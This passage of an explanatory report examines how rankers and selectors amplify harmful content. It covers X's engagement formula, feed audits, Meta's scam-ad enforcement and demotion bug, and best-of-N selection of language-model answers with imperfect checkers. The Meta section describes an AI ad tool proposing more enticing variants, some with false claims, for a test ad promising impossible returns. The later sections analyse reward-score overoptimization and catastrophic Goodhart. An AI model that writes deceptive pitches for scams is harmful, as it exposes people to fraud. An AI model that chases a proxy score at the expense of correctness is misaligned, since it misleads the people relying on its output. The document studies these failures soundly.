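A ranker's formula also determines which posts benefit, because it sets the value of each kind of reaction. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker that X published in 2023, trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election, and simulated how far tweets would spread under different formulas. They labeled a tweet low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable sources, and high-credibility if it linked to a mainstream news outlet.

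In 2023 X's formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Because the formula adds the weighted terms, a rise of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like offsets a fall of one point in the predicted chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this substitution engagement fungibility. They regard replies and quotes as thoughtful responses, which require reading and writing, and likes and retweets as instant reactions, which take one click.

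Low-credibility tweets get more of their engagement from instant reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of a low-credibility tweet's replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46.4% for a high-credibility one. An additive formula therefore gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than a formula that requires replies would.

Low-credibility tweets still received, on average, only about a third as many views on X as high-credibility tweets. Even among tweets with equal engagement, the simulated ranker gave low-credibility tweets a lower average score, 3.9 compared with 4.4. δ was therefore negative relative to mainstream news, and the dispute is over how negative it should be.

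Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74% of them increased it. X's own change in 2026, which reduced the reply weight to 5, had no detectable effect in the simulation.

A method called a reflective-threshold gate was more successful. The gate multiplies a tweet's whole score by a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier is one half when the points from predicted replies and quotes equal a chosen threshold. It approaches 1 well above the threshold and falls toward 0 below it. The gate has no information about which site a tweet links to, but it gave 63% of low-credibility tweets a multiplier below one half, compared with 47% of high-credibility tweets. With total exposure held fixed, the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets fell by 3% to 8%, depending on the threshold.

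Fungibility may not explain most of this effect. Even if the ranker were certain that a user would like and retweet a tweet, those predictions would add only 1.5 points to its score. About four fifths of the average low-credibility tweet's score came from predicted replies. When Li and Gao set the weights of likes and retweets to zero, so that nothing could substitute for a thoughtful response, they got only 6.9% of the gate's benefit.

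A likelier explanation for much of the benefit is that the gate exaggerates existing differences in score. The simulation gives each tweet exposure in proportion to its score, so a gate that shrinks low scores and spares high ones shifts exposure toward tweets that were already ahead, even where the order barely changes. Li and Gao's test fits this explanation. Their gate reduced the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets by about 38 views per tweet, where a typical tweet gets about 100. The reduction was only 12 views smaller with a comparison gate that required likes and retweets instead. But the two gates demoted different tweets, and only the original selectively demoted those that depended most on one-click reactions.

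The gate also left the top 10% of tweets unchanged and mostly rearranged the middle of the ranking. Li and Gao present this as an advantage, because the feed loses no engagement. But a strict ranker shows people only the top, so changes in the middle may have little effect on what they see.

The gate also does not detect falsehood. Among 400 tweets rated by a language model, it demoted misleading tweets slightly less than the rest. A second test, on 851 tweets with Community Notes (fact-checks written by X's users), showed a difference in the same direction. The bank rumor, with its many frightened replies, would have passed such a gate.

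The results for different weights and gates all depend on a simulated ranker much smaller than X's. The credibility labels also describe the reliability of a source, not the truth of each claim.

### Divisive posts that readers do not want

Two audits studied the live feed rather than a simulation, though neither singles out posts that break the rules. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each user's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

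The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Among only the political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) had earlier found that the ranker favored emotional and toxic tweets.

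Users rated the political tweets that the ranker chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although they rated the ranked tweets as a whole slightly higher, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So people gave more attention to a feed whose political tweets they rated lower, much as Zuckerberg had described.

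The audit is evidence that a real engagement ranker favors some of the qualities that harmful posts often have. Its effect sizes are not values of δ, because they compare the contents of two feeds and not the scores of two kinds of post. Most angry or partisan tweets also break no rule, so a filter that lets them through has made no error.

Asking users what they want is not a straightforward way to identify harm either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by that user's own ratings, the feed became less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

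The second audit raises a problem for the view that replies are a sign of quality. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users professed in 2024, such as tradition or caring for others, with those that the posts in their feeds expressed. The accounts users followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that X promoted from those accounts tended to express opposing values, with a correlation of −0.15.

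Participants liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted far less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. One explanation is that people often reply to argue. If so, a formula that rewards predicted replies also rewards posts that provoke people, and a gate that requires replies would let those posts through. These findings rest on little data, since only 149 participants supplied reactions and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies.

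### Reported videos on Kuaishou

Video apps closely track how long people watch, and data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, complicate the claim that unwanted content holds people's attention. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a month of viewing in 2022 by 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video with the "report" or "do not recommend" button. The percentage of each video that people watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos. For both kinds of video, many people left almost at once and many others watched to the end.

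Because the data cover only videos that Kuaishou had already chosen to show, they could hide an advantage for flagged videos, even though they suggest that a ranker based on watch time would neither favor nor penalize them. In the bell-curve model, a δ of 1 shrinks to a gap of 0.12 among the top 1%, where the average bad item scores 2.79 and the average good one 2.67. A ranker could therefore amplify flagged videos ninefold, and they would still look ordinary in the viewing data. The researchers could not test this because the dataset does not include Kuaishou's ranking scores.

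Other features of the data could mislead in the opposite direction. Flagging a video takes several taps, and the video may keep playing in the meantime, which would lengthen its viewing time. A flag also shows only that one person did not want a video, which may not have broken any rule. More than 95% of these users flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw, so the unflagged videos must include many unwanted ones. De Toni and colleagues conclude that engagement and perceived harm are not fully correlated, which is a safer reading than that the two are unrelated.

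### No study observes a live filter and ranker together

To calculate the amplification factor for a real feed, a researcher would need to know which posts broke the rules, which of those the filter missed, and how many views the ranker then gave them. No study described here has all three for the same posts. Tonneau and colleagues could identify hateful tweets and check whether they were still up, but they had no view counts and used ten minutes of reactions instead. Milli and colleagues saw which posts a live ranker selected, but did not check them against the platform's rules. Li and Gao could change the ranker freely, but it was their own reconstruction, and their simulation had no filter.

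Even with complete records from one feed, researchers could not separate the ranker's effect from the posts' own appeal, because people share alarming news in chronological feeds too. To isolate the ranker's effect, they would have to show similar groups of people the same pool of posts in different orders and compare how many views the harmful posts get.

A platform could measure the amplification factor directly by drawing two random samples, one of posts that pass its filter and one of post views in the feed. People would label both samples, and the platform would divide the harmful share of the views by the harmful share of the posts. The Twitter audit used a similar pair of samples, but with early reactions in place of views.

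## Two failures at Meta: scam advertising and the demotion bug

Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, contain some of the information that outside researchers lack. They describe two cases in which harmful material reached people even though Meta had already flagged much of it. In one, Meta suspected advertisers of fraud but did not ban them. In the other, a software fault stopped Facebook's feed from demoting posts that fact-checkers had judged false.

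### Fifteen billion scam ads a day

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a cache of Meta's documents (Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to a document from December 2024, Meta showed people "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, an estimated 15 billion times a day. Meta has about 3.56 billion daily users, according to County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), so the average is about four a day per user.

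Another document put Meta's income from these ads at about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate, which also covered illegal casinos, banned medical products and other forbidden goods, came to 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

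Neither estimate yields an amplification factor, because neither gives the share of scams among the ads that competed for a place.

### A ban only at 95% certainty

Before each auction for ad space, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Suppose the estimates are calibrated, meaning that 90% of advertisers with an estimate of 90% are fraudulent. The threshold prevents Meta from banning any of them, so the pipeline as a whole misses these frauds even though the classifier's estimates are accurate.

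Any threshold implies a judgment about costs. If p is the probability of fraud, a ban does more good than harm when

p × (harm from one fraudulent advertiser) > (1 − p) × (harm from one wrongful ban)

At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal if a wrongful ban is 19 times as harmful as leaving a fraudulent advertiser alone. That ratio might be reasonable if the ban would hit a small shop that depends on its Facebook ads and few people would see the fraud. It is much harder to defend for large advertisers. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been spending $67 million a month.

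Other rules were most lenient with the biggest spenders. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. A rule meant to limit harm would require less certainty of fraud before blocking an advertiser that reaches more people.

Large Chinese ad agencies had a further protection. When the automated system flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to a Meta document, the delay was long enough for scammers to gain "massive impressions".

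According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. That is 1.5% of the revenue that Meta broadly estimated came from forbidden ads, and revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted toward the limit too. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

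Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement policy mattered at least as much as the technology. Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

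A lower threshold would not have caught every scam, because even a classifier that applied Meta's written rules perfectly would have missed some. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke those rules. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Charging suspected scammers more

In 2024, Meta introduced what it called penalty bids for advertisers below the threshold. A likely scammer had to pay more than other advertisers to win the same auction.

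There is a good case for the surcharge as a deterrent. A ban is all or nothing, so a platform that is 70% sure about each of ten advertisers must either expel about three honest ones or leave about seven frauds alone. A surcharge can rise with suspicion, and an honest advertiser who pays it by mistake can stay in business, so the platform can act on much weaker evidence. A surcharge also lets the auction use the classifier's score, whereas a yes-or-no decision would discard most of the information in it.

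But the most profitable frauds can best afford the penalty. Suppose an honest shop bids $2 a click and the penalty forces suspected scammers to bid more than twice that, just over $4, to outbid the shop. A seller of fake sunglasses who makes $3 from an average click drops out, but a fake investment fund that makes $10 still wins and keeps nearly $6. The penalty reduces the number of scams, but those that remain tend to be the ones that take the most from each victim.

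According to the documents, Meta expected to sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which would offset some of the lost revenue. Stone said later tests found fewer user reports of scams and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If Meta accepted that fall, profiting from the surcharge was probably not its only aim.

The fall in reports is weaker evidence. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much to celebrate it. Reuters reported that by 2023 users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but people who expect no response may stop reporting either kind of scam. To find out whether the penalty worked, Meta would need people to check a random sample of ad views from before and after it was introduced.

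The County of Santa Clara, in California, rejects this idea, arguing in its lawsuit that Meta had already identified these ads as likely scams and needed only to refuse them. That argument is persuasive for an advertiser with a 0.90 probability of being a scammer, but much less so for one at 0.55, where a ban would be wrong almost half the time.

### How personalization weakens the penalty

Meta's ad system also predicts what each person will respond to. According to the documents, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more scam ads, because the system tries to match ads to a person's interests and treats a click as a sign of interest.

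An auction with made-up numbers shows how this combines with the threshold and the penalty. A fake investment fund has a fraud score of 0.90, so Meta does not ban it. It bids $4 a click, but the penalty makes that bid count as $2 in the auction. An honest shop bids $2.50, and the auction weights both bids by the predicted chance of a click.

| Person who might see the ad | Fake fund | Honest shop | Winner |
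|---|---|---|---|
| Has never clicked on a scam | $2 × 1% = 2.0 cents | $2.50 × 1% = 2.5 cents | Shop |
| Clicked on a similar scam last week | $2 × 3% = 6.0 cents | $2.50 × 1% = 2.5 cents | Fake fund |

The penalty protects the typical person but not the person most likely to lose money. To protect both, it would have to cut the value of the bid by about 80%. Scam ads could therefore fall sharply on average across all users while the people at greatest risk saw nearly as many as before.

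The classifier's threshold prevents wrongful bans, the auction finds the most valuable bid, and the personalization model predicts clicks, but none of them measures how much harm an ad will do to the person who sees it.

Meta's real auction also adds a "quality" value to each bid, based partly on the ad's relevance to the audience. The county argues that if scams get a low value, Meta has in effect recognized them and runs them anyway, and if they get a high value, Meta is helping them win. The first claim is weak because an ad can also get a low value for being irrelevant. The second could be true of convincing scams that look like relevant ads, but the county does not have the scores to show that this is common.

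Some of the selection happens before the auction. In November 2025 Horwitz placed test ads that offered a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool used AI to suggest ten variants, one of which read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta offered to test them all and spend the money on those that performed best. Horwitz declined, partly because some of the new claims were false. If a real scammer accepted, the tool would favor the most enticing of the ten pitches.

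### Blocked in Taiwan, shown elsewhere

Meta's experience in Taiwan shows how an optimizer can undo part of a filter's effect. Taiwan required platforms to verify the identity of all advertisers. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported a 96% fall in investment scams, but it had also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting portal.

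Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in the advertiser's other target countries. A March 2025 document noted that the revenue moved to those countries and that the harm would move too. A test within Taiwan would have recorded only the improvement. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside other tools.

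### What the removal figures measure

Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company also took down 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers that year. Stone had earlier said that user reports of scam ads fell 58% in 18 months.

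These figures show that Meta removes scams on a huge scale, but the 92% is a share of only the scam ads that Meta removed. It leaves out those Meta never removed, so it doesn't measure the filter's recall. People may also have seen the ads that Meta removed before anyone reported them.

The number of removals also can't be compared with the 15 billion daily showings, because one ad may account for hundreds of showings. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research group, estimated that 5.9 million scam ads had a combined reach of 2.34 billion, or about 400 per ad, before Meta removed them after the group reported them (SecurityBrief UK, *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports*, 2026).

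### Lawsuits, regulators and new targets in 2026

The Reuters reports led to a series of lawsuits. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A class action over personalization, filed in November, alleges that Meta steered victims of cryptocurrency scams toward ads for fake recovery services (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*).

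Meta is contesting these allegations. One issue is Section 230, the US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The plaintiffs stress the parts of the pipeline that belong to Meta, such as its auction, targeting and AI writing tools. In a case about ads that impersonated financial professionals, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

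The European Union may have more influence on Meta's calculations. On December 3, 2026, regulators said in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it. They asked for advertiser verification, better reporting tools and the exchange of warning signals with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

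If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In the internal documents, Meta had expected penalties of at most $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion a year it earned from the riskiest scam ads.

Meta has also expanded advertiser verification. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and it now aims for 90%, PPC Land (2026) reported. These shares can overstate how many advertisers are verified, because a few large advertisers spend so much. In November 2026, Meta's policy director for Türkiye said that half of its advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Even at 90%, unverified advertisers would bring in nearly $20 billion a year, more than Meta's estimate of its revenue from all forbidden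 ads in 2024.

The company's internal target for those ads has a similar weakness. Meta planned to cut their share of revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of more than a quarter. But total revenue grew from $164.5 billion to about $201 billion. If 7.3% of the 2025 total came from forbidden ads, revenue from them fell by only 12%, from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

### The feed that stopped demoting flagged posts

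Facebook demotes many posts that fact-checkers judge false, so that fewer people see them. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main list of posts that users see. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (March 2022), the feed had been distributing posts it should have demoted, and their views had risen by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

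Detection had worked, since fact-checkers had reviewed the posts and the system had their verdicts. The failure was that the verdicts did not lower the posts' ranking as they should have. Suppose Facebook demotes a post by shrinking its score, as X does with posts from strangers. If the bank rumor scores 0.33 and the multiplier is 0.3, its final score is about 0.10, below the holiday photograph's 0.15. If the ranker does not apply the multiplier, the rumor keeps its 0.33 and ranks above the photograph.

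A post that loses its demotion returns to the rank set by its predicted engagement, so the rise in views does not require a boost. News reports nevertheless often described the fault as a boost, and Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, wrote of "promotion" in place of demotion.

A 30% rise suggests that demotion failed only part of the time. If demotion normally halves a post's views, a complete failure would double them, so a 30% rise would mean it failed in about three cases in ten. If demotion normally removes 80% of views, a complete failure would multiply them by five, and a 30% rise would mean it failed in only one case in 13. An intermittent fault would also fit the way the surge came and went.

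The internal report also said that the failure exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". That is the share of views the fault could have affected, not the share that showed harmful content.

Meta confirmed the problem but played down its effects. According to Search Engine Land, Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had found inconsistent demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. Silicon Republic reported that Meta also said the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". A long-term average can stay almost unchanged while views of a small category of posts rise by 30% for a few weeks, so both accounts may be accurate.

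The fault dated from 2019, two years before anyone noticed its effects, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022). A more accurate misinformation detector would not have helped, because the ranker was failing to demote posts that had been correctly flagged. A better classifier would have helped with the scam ads, by scoring more of the frauds above 95%. Restoring the demotions required no new compromise between catching bad posts and sparing good ones, so Meta had good reason to do it once its engineers found the fault. But lowering the threshold for banning advertisers would have meant more wrongful bans and less revenue, and Meta left it at 95% even though its own staff had measured the harm.

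## Choosing among many AI answers with an imperfect checker

Errors can also multiply inside a single language-model product that drafts several answers and shows one. Any increase comes from selection alone, because no model is retrained and no scammer adapts.

### Resampling until an answer passes

The simplest design draws answers one at a time and returns the first one the checker accepts. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Each draw is right and passes with probability p, or is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the system discards it and draws again with the same odds. The accuracy of the answer that finally passes therefore depends only on how passing answers divide into right and wrong:

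accuracy of accepted answers = p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If p is 0.2 and f is 0.1, this is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. If p is 0.05 and f is still 0.1, it is 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. Drawing more answers cannot raise either figure.

If the system gives up after N draws, its success rate is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one draw passes. When p is 0.2, the user gets a right answer 20% of the time with one draw, 58% with five, 69% with ten and 71% with twenty. With a perfect checker, twenty draws would give a right answer 99% of the time. The chance that the user gets a wrong answer rises from 8% with one draw to 29% with twenty. The checker still catches nine in ten wrong answers, but each rejection leads to another draw, which may be a wrong answer that it misses.

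Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this ceiling and measured it on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few tests that come with each task as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

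The ceiling is lower still if the checker also rejects some right answers. In the first example, rejecting half of them would lower the ceiling from 71% to 56%. Stroebl and colleagues regard such rejections as the lesser problem because the system can always draw again. That is true for a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs and so has an f of zero, but with an f of 0.1, every extra draw is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer.

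Where no usable checker exists, a system can return the model's most common answer, but this can discard many correct answers that the model gives less often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on competition mathematics problems. With thousands of samples per problem, at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, but a majority vote was right on only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote is right only if the model's most common answer is right, and more samples only make it clearer which answer that is.

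### Hard questions use up the extra attempts

Across many questions, accepted answers become less reliable with more attempts, because the easy questions get accepted answers early and leave mostly hard ones for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model has an 87% chance of success per attempt on the 58% of tasks that are easy for it, and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. These figures determine the outcomes of each attempt for the tasks that reach it.

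| Attempt | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 56% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 64% |

After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and a third attempt is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a working program does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one attempt, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it should not try at all.

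In the experiments, when the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a working program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. The best number varied a good deal between models when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

Predictions of how much resampling will help are also too optimistic if they ignore differences in difficulty between problems. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar reports that the actual rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

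### Weaker and stronger models

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models the difference was so large that unlimited resampling against the original tests could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. The ceiling formula predicts this pattern even if the checker is equally good at catching every model's mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, at a fixed f, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong rises as p falls.

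But f is not fixed, and it moves in the opposite direction. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from each of 17 models passed the original HumanEval tests. The average was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's are nearly right and fail only in cases the tests leave out.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those values of f, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's rate is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is far more likely to be accepted.

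A team that upgrades its model therefore cannot assume that its checker still catches the same share of errors. With reward models, recalibrating the acceptance threshold can solve much of this problem. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests can't be recalibrated this way because it has no threshold to adjust.

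### When the highest score stops being the best answer

Best-of-N relies on a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so it returns a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this comparison to work out how accuracy changes with N.

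With two samples, accuracy depends on whether a typical right answer outscores a typical wrong one, but with very many it depends on how spread out the scores are, as in the simulation of unsafe answers by Wachi and colleagues. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves and right answers have the higher average. Accuracy then climbs toward 100% with more samples, as long as the scores of wrong answers are no more spread out than those of right answers. If they are more spread out, accuracy rises at first and then falls toward zero. If right answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the first extra samples reduce accuracy and later ones raise it.

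The turning point comes from a standard approximation. The highest of n draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Write c for right answers and w for wrong ones. Setting the two highest scores equal gives

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

and solving for n gives

n* ≈ exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.5 points larger, the turning point n* is exp((1/0.5)²/2), or about 7. Doubling the difference in averages, or halving the difference in standard deviations, raises it to about 3,000.

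The formula estimates the point where the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. The estimate is also rough when n is small. To see how rough, suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A direct calculation then gives the accuracy of best-of-N.

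| Answers drawn (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answer is right | 50% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at five samples, close to the estimate of seven. By 64 samples, the system does no better than picking an answer at random, despite doing 64 times the work. Accuracy falls because the highest score keeps rising with more samples, and past a certain point a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. An answer that scores 1.8 is right 69% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right 37% of the time and one that scores 5 only 12%.

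### Light tails, heavy tails and how bad it can get

A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people own many thousands of times the average.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive what happens as the number of candidate answers grows when a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors have a light tail, error alone can rarely produce an extreme score, so an answer that gets one is probably good as well as lucky. If the errors have a heavy tail, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality.

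| Errors in the score | Quality of the returned answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, the same for all answers | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (a somewhat heavier tail) | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to that of a random pick |
| Bell curve, but wider for bad answers | Can end below a random pick |

In the simulations with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, quality always peaked and then fell within 512 samples. A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the peak and lessened the fall but did not prevent it.

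The first and last rows show why a bell curve can lead to good results in one analysis and bad results in another. When errors are equally large for good and bad answers, high scores remain informative. Yano and colleagues find a collapse to zero because wrong answers in their analysis have a wider spread, which makes the scorer least reliable on the answers it should reject.

Theorists also disagree about how much protection best-of-N offers in comparison with other ways of optimizing a score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that when scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its overall behavior barely changes, as measured by KL divergence, the usual gauge of such drift. They called this catastrophic Goodhart. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*,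 argue that best-of-N escapes the severe form, because N draws can reach only so far into the tail. They prove that the average score of the selected answer grows no faster than about

(ln N)^(1/θ)

where θ is 2 for a bell curve and less than 1 for heavy tails. At N = 1,000, this quantity is about 2.6 when θ is 2 and about 48 when θ is 0.5.

The proof doesn't cover distributions with the heaviest tails, such as wealth. More importantly, it bounds the proxy score but not the loss of true quality. In the bell-curve example, accuracy falls to 21% even though the top score grows very slowly.

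Limiting drift can also fail to prevent harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that best-of-N can shift the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln N, but that a small shift is enough to do harm if the scorer misjudges answers close to those the model already gives. The harm depends on which answers the scorer overrates, and drawing more samples can turn up rarer errors.

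### How often real reward models fail

The evidence from real reward models is mixed. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, the combination that produces a turning point. In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall.

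Gui and colleagues found that failures were rare and confined to programming. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question. In six combinations, all involving MBPP with its extended tests, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy. With InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers was 17.1 points less accurate than taking a single answer.

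The two studies differ in their reward models, their tasks, and the largest number of answers (N) they tested. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so a test with 32 answers cannot rule out such a flaw.

Small changes in how a system uses a reward model can also affect the results. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model called Tulu the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6 points between 4 and 256 samples. Accuracy did not clearly drop when they kept the usual format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar input format may have caused much of the drop.

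### Choosing less greedily

One remedy is to keep all the samples but pick the final answer at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In soft best-of-N, an answer's weight in the draw grows exponentially with its score. A more cautious method makes the weight proportional to the score. Under the exponential rule at a typical strict setting, an answer that scores 0.9 might be 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.6, compared with 1.5 times as likely under the proportional rule.

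*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts between these rules for each question. It uses the gaps among the top scores and becomes more cautious when many answers crowd near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this crowding a heavy tail, but Gui and colleagues use the term differently. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests, ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined as N rose to 1,024. The cautious rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher quality than the cautious rule.

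Best-of-Tails needs no labeled answers, which makes it easy to deploy, but its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. The shape of the scores also does not indicate whether the high-scoring answers are correct. Gui and colleagues did no better than chance when they tried to predict where a smaller N would help from the spread of the top scores alone, though they did not test Best-of-Tails itself.

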